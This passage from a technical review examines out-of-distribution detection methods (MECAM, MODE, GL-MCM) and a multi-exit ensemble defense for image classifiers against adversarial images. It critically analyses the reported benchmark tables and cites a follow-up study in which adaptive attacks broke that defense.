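Chen and colleagues trained networks on two medical datasets. ISIC19 contains about 25,000 training images of skin lesions, and PathMNIST has about 90,000 images of tissue in nine classes. The OOD images were two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and COVID-19), 200 head scans (HeadCT) and a set of natural scenes (iSUN).

The table gives FPR95 in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for MECAM, and the second is the lowest among seven other detectors, including maximum softmax, energy and MOOD.

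| ID images and network | RSNA | COVID-19 | HeadCT | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.6 / 38.5 | 13.7 / 26.9 | 6.0 / 24.5 | 17.1 / 37.3 |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 2.9 / 98.8 | 13.4 / 97.5 | 24.5 / 55.0 | 32.0 / 46.5 |
| Tissue, ResNet-18 | 6.8 / 15.8 | 13.6 / 28.1 | 6.0 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 39.2 |
| Tissue, ResNet-50 | 0.3 / 6.3 | 2.8 / 10.0 | 3.5 / 21.5 | 4.3 / 73.0 |

MECAM had the lowest FPR95 in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was ResNet-18 trained on tissue and tested on head scans, where MOOD did better.

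These tests are easy, though, because skin and tissue images are in colour, while X-rays and head scans are normally grey. A rule that rejects images without colour would probably catch almost all of the medical OOD images. Yet with the skin-trained ResNet-50, all seven other detectors accepted more than 97% of the chest X-rays, so beating them there is not a strong result. The natural scenes may be a better test because they are in colour, and MECAM still accepted 17% to 32% of them when the ID images were skin lesions.

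None of the OOD sets is near-OOD. A clinic would more often need to recognise near-OOD cases, such as a skin disease missing from the training data or tissue from an unfamiliar kind of tumour. Rai and colleagues found that layer fusion in medical versions of CLIP performed around or below chance on such cases. They could be especially hard for MECAM, because an unfamiliar lesion is still a distinct spot on the skin. The map would probably highlight it, and masking it would change the features much as masking a familiar lesion does.

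MOOD's results were erratic. On the RSNA chest X-rays, its FPR95 was 16% for the tissue-trained ResNet-18, 48% for the tissue-trained ResNet-50, and 99% or more for both networks trained on skin. With the skin-trained ResNet-18, an ordinary energy score from the last exit did much better, at 51%. One possible reason is that smooth grey X-rays compress well, so MOOD would send them to early exits, which are weaker in a ResNet than in the MSDNet for which Lin and colleagues designed the method. Chen and colleagues do not investigate this, so the comparison cannot show whether combining exits is better than choosing one.

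The published table also probably swaps the FPR95 and AUROC values of three detectors for ResNet-18 and skin images. With 200 head scans, FPR95 must be a multiple of 0.5%, but these detectors have values such as 60.68% under FPR95 and round numbers such as 92.50% under AUROC. The best competing result for ResNet-18 and skin images comes from a different detector, so any swap does not affect it.

### What each exit adds

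To see which exits matter, Chen and colleagues built the mask from every combination of the four maps, using a ResNet-50 and the RSNA chest X-rays. The table shows most of the combinations.

| Exits that supply the map | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.03 | 56.10 |
| 2 | 95.38 | 29.17 |
| 3 | 98.62 | 7.25 |
| 4 (last) | 99.49 | 1.37 |
| 1 and 2 | 97.41 | 15.01 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 99.37 | 1.80 |
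| 1 and 4 | 98.08 | 8.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 99.39 | 1.24 |
| 3 and 4 | 99.66 | 0.75 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 99.68 | 0.41 |
| All four | 99.69 | 0.30 |

Combining maps helped a lot when every map was fairly poor. Exits 1 and 2 together had about half the FPR95 of exit 2 alone, and the first three exits together nearly matched the last one. This suggests that the maps' errors only partly overlap. But the last exit alone was close to perfect, which left little to gain. It accepted 73 of the 5,337 X-rays, while the full combination accepted 16.

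Adding only the first exit to the last made detection worse, raising FPR95 from 1.37% to 8.00%. Adding the first exit to the other three slightly lowered FPR95, from 0.41% to 0.30%, a difference of six X-rays. The first exit's map probably does less harm as one of four maps than as one of two. Adding only exit 2 to the last exit slightly improved FPR95 but slightly worsened AUROC. Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the small differences could be due to chance.

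The table is also probably mislabelled. It lists ISIC19 as the ID dataset, but its result for all four exits, 99.69% and 0.30%, is identical to the paper's main result for PathMNIST with the same network. The main result for ISIC19 is 99.20% and 2.90%. The ablation was therefore most likely run on tissue images. If the label is correct, the main ISIC19 result with four exits is worse than the ablation's result for the last exit alone. Either way, there is no reliable evidence that combining exits improves detection for skin images.

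Chen and colleagues also tested masks from Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, two other ways of drawing an activation map from a single layer. With a ResNet-50 and RSNA X-rays, Grad-CAM had an FPR95 of 94% for skin and 84% for tissue, and LayerCAM had 58% and 83%. They attribute MECAM's advantage to its use of several depths. But in the ablation, the last exit alone had an FPR95 of 1.37%, so nearly all of the advantage must come from something else, such as the softmax over classes or the joint training. The paper does not include a ResNet trained with only one exit, which would show how much joint training contributes.

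### Regional features need their own training

Detectors can also combine a feature vector for the whole image with vectors for separate regions. All the vectors come from the same deep layer, so "local" here refers only to image regions, not to layer depth. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2023) do this in *From Global to Local* with a method called MODE. They argue that two photographs of the same kind of object can have very different whole-image features if their backgrounds differ, while the regions that contain the object still look alike.

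In an ordinary convolutional network, the last layer stores a feature vector at each position, and averaging these vectors gives the global one. For small CIFAR images, MODE takes a 4 × 4 grid of such vectors and merges neighbours to leave five. For the global vector and each regional one, it finds the distance r to the 50th nearest vector among all the global and regional vectors of the training images. The novelty score is the smallest of these distances:

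s(x) = min( r(whole image), r(region 1), r(region 2), … )

MODE therefore treats an image as familiar if any part of it looks familiar. ES-OOD, which has one boundary at each layer, instead rejects an image if it falls outside the boundary at any layer. MODE's rule suits a known dog in front of an unusual background. It could fail on an unknown animal standing on ordinary grass, since the grass may resemble grass in the training images.

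The regional vectors of an ordinary network were of no use. Zhang and colleagues explain that training adjusts only the average of the vectors, so the vector for a single position need not mean anything by itself. They therefore add a training loss that compares images region by region. An attention step first matches similar regions in two images. The loss then pulls the matched regions together if the images belong to the same class and pushes them apart if not.

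The table shows the separate effects of this training and of using regions at test time. The networks are ResNet-34s trained on CIFAR-100, and the figures are percentages averaged over five OOD sets. Contrastive training already pulls whole images of the same class together.

| Training | Global only: FPR95 | Global and regional: FPR95 | Global only: AUROC | Global and regional: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
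| Ordinary | 66.8 | 66.5 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| Ordinary, then regional fine-tuning | 50.6 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| Contrastive | 60.2 | 60.5 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Contrastive, then regional fine-tuning | 54.3 | 50.5 | 85.9 | 87.9 |

The paper's main result is a 19-point improvement in FPR95 over a nearest-neighbour detector on an ordinary network. About 16 of these points come from the extra training, which also improves the global vector, and only 3 from using regional vectors in the detector. More than half of the 19 points come from a single OOD set, cropped LSUN scenes. On that set, FPR95 improved from 88% to 35%, but AUROC worsened slightly, from 74% to 72%.

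The gains were small on photographs of new classes. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, MODE raised AUROC on NINCO from 84.1% to 85.1% and lowered FPR95 from 66.1% to 64.4%. These gains include any effect of the extra training, so the regional vectors may have contributed even less.

Searching several vectors for each image also takes longer. MODE took 1.5 milliseconds per CIFAR image, compared with 0.14 for the global detector. When it searched only 5% of the training images, the time fell to 0.12 milliseconds, but FPR95 rose from 50.5% to 54.1%.

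These features are only approximately regional. In a ResNet-34, each last-layer position has a receptive field larger than a whole CIFAR image, so its vector can reflect content outside its own region. CLIP's patch features can too, because the patches exchange information in every layer.

### Matching patches with words

CLIP's patch vectors are useful for novelty detection without further training. GL-MCM, the patch-level score that appeared earlier as a baseline and inside Voyager, combines them with maximum concept matching (MCM), which compares the whole image with the name of each class. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, define the score as

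S(x) = max over c of p(c | x) + λ · max over i and c of p(c | patch i)

where p(c | patch i) is the softmax probability of class c for patch i, and λ sets how much the patches count. CLIP normally merges its patch vectors into one before comparing it with text. GL-MCM leaves out the merging, so each patch can match a class by itself.

The score is designed for pictures that contain both known and unknown objects, and such pictures count as in-distribution (ID). ImageNet photographs of stretchers usually include people, for example, and a detector that rejected them for that reason would be impractical. In a photograph with a small cradle, the whole-image score was too low because other objects dominated, but a patch matched "cradle". A photograph of a jacamar had the reverse problem. The bird filled much of the frame, so no single patch showed enough of it.

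The table gives results for CLIP's ViT-B/16. The MS-COCO and Pascal-VOC images each contain one known class and at least one unknown class. Miyai and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for ImageNet and to 1 for the other two datasets.

| ID images | Whole image: AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Patches only: AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Both: AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.8 | 42.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 91.5 | 35.3 |
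| MS-COCO | 85.6 | 74.0 | 83.7 | 65.3 | 87.9 | 62.2 |
| Pascal-VOC | 92.9 | 38.9 | 88.1 | 48.7 | 93.8 | 31.1 |

Adding the whole-image and patch scores gave the best results on all three datasets, even on ImageNet, where the patches alone did poorly. Taking the higher of the two scores instead gave an FPR95 of 51.5% on ImageNet, worse than using the whole image alone. One patch that matches by accident is enough to raise the maximum, while the sum still depends on the rest of the image.

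Better regional features can make the global score almost unnecessary. When Miyai and colleagues replaced CLIP's patch features with those of SAN, a model trained to locate objects, the regional score alone had an FPR95 of 16.4% on Pascal-VOC, and adding the global score lowered it only to 16.3%. On ImageNet, however, adding the global score cut FPR95 from 48.3% to 32.9%.

The results for textures show why the three senses of "local" should be kept apart. ES-OOD's shallow layers were good at detecting textures, but CLIP's patches were very bad at it. With ImageNet as the ID set, the patches alone had an AUROC of 59% on Textures, and adding them to the global score lowered its AUROC from 86.1% to 85.5%. A deep patch vector describes what a region might show, so a striped patch may match "zebra". The effect of adding patches depends on the network, however. In the ResNet-50 version of CLIP,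 it improved detection, lowering FPR95 on Textures from 60% to 46%.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues compared regions and depths more directly by testing GL-MCM alongside their average over several layers. The table lists AUROCs in per cent for three scores, all using CLIP's ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as the ID set.

| OOD set | Whole image, last layer | Whole image and patches, last layer | Whole image, several layers |
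|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 94.6 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| SUN (scenes) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 89.7 |
| Places (scenes) | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Textures | 86.2 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| NINCO (near-OOD) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 81.0 |
| SSB-Hard (near-OOD) | 62.7 | 66.1 | 70.4 |

Adding patches and adding layers both improved near-OOD detection, but adding layers improved it about twice as much or more. Adding layers was also far better than adding patches on textures, but worse on SUN. The two can be combined, and in the Voyager experiments a fixed set of layers with GL-MCM scores did better than the last layer alone.

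### Several resolutions against an attacker

Fort and Lakshminarayanan, whose 4 × 4 copies appeared at the start of this section, also combined resolutions and depths, but to build a classifier that resists adversarial images, in which an attacker has changed the pixels slightly to cause a wrong answer. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still gets right under attack. In their tests, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

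The network receives copies of a CIFAR image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy gets random noise, small shifts and slight changes in colour and contrast. The network enlarges the copies to the same size and passes them into its first layer together. Exits at many layers of a frozen backbone then classify the image.

When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered images to make the last layer misclassify them, the accuracy of most intermediate exits barely changed. For example, the middle layers still classified a picture of a dog correctly when the last exit classified it as a car. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on middle and late ones. The reason for using several exits was that their errors had low correlation, which an ensemble needs.

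Averaging the logits would lose this advantage, because one wrong exit can outweigh the rest. Suppose three exits give logits for "dog" and "car" of (3, 1), (4, 1) and (0, 20). The averages are 2.3 and 7.3, so "car" wins. CrossMax instead subtracts each exit's highest logit from all its logits, which gives (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest value across the exits, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Finally, it takes the median for each class, or the third-highest value when the classifiers are exits of one network. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

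On a standard set of attacks, a network that takes input at several resolutions had a robust accuracy of 41% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100. Combining its exits with CrossMax raised these figures to 53% and 46%. Combining three such networks gave 72% and 48%, close to the best published result on CIFAR-10 and above the best on CIFAR-100. Unlike the competing methods, this one used no adversarial images in training.

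Most of the robustness disappeared under stronger tests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with its published code and first repeated the standard attacks. (Jie Zhang led this work, and Ji Zhang led the work on MODE.) Robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, roughly in line with the original claims. Attacks adapted to the classifier's design reduced it to 11% and 14%. These figures come from a corrected version of the report, issued after Fort found a bug that had let the attack change pixels by more than the permitted amount.

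The explanation is gradient masking. Standard attacks use gradients to find pixel changes that will mislead a network. The random noise and CrossMax made those gradients a poor guide, so the attacks failed even though misleading changes existed. Zhang and colleagues did not test the combination of three networks that had reached 72%, because its trained weights were not public. They also did not measure how much of the remaining robustness came from the resolutions and how much from the exits.

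Fort and Lakshminarayanan also suggest using disagreement between layers to detect tampered images, since the intermediate exits stayed accurate when an attack targeted only the last one. The later results show that a small change can mislead enough exits at once to alter the combined answer, so an attacker who knows about this check might be able to avoid it. Ordinary novel images are not designed to fool every exit, so the low robust accuracy is not evidence against combining depths for these images. The independence of the layers under single-layer attacks is not good evidence for it either.
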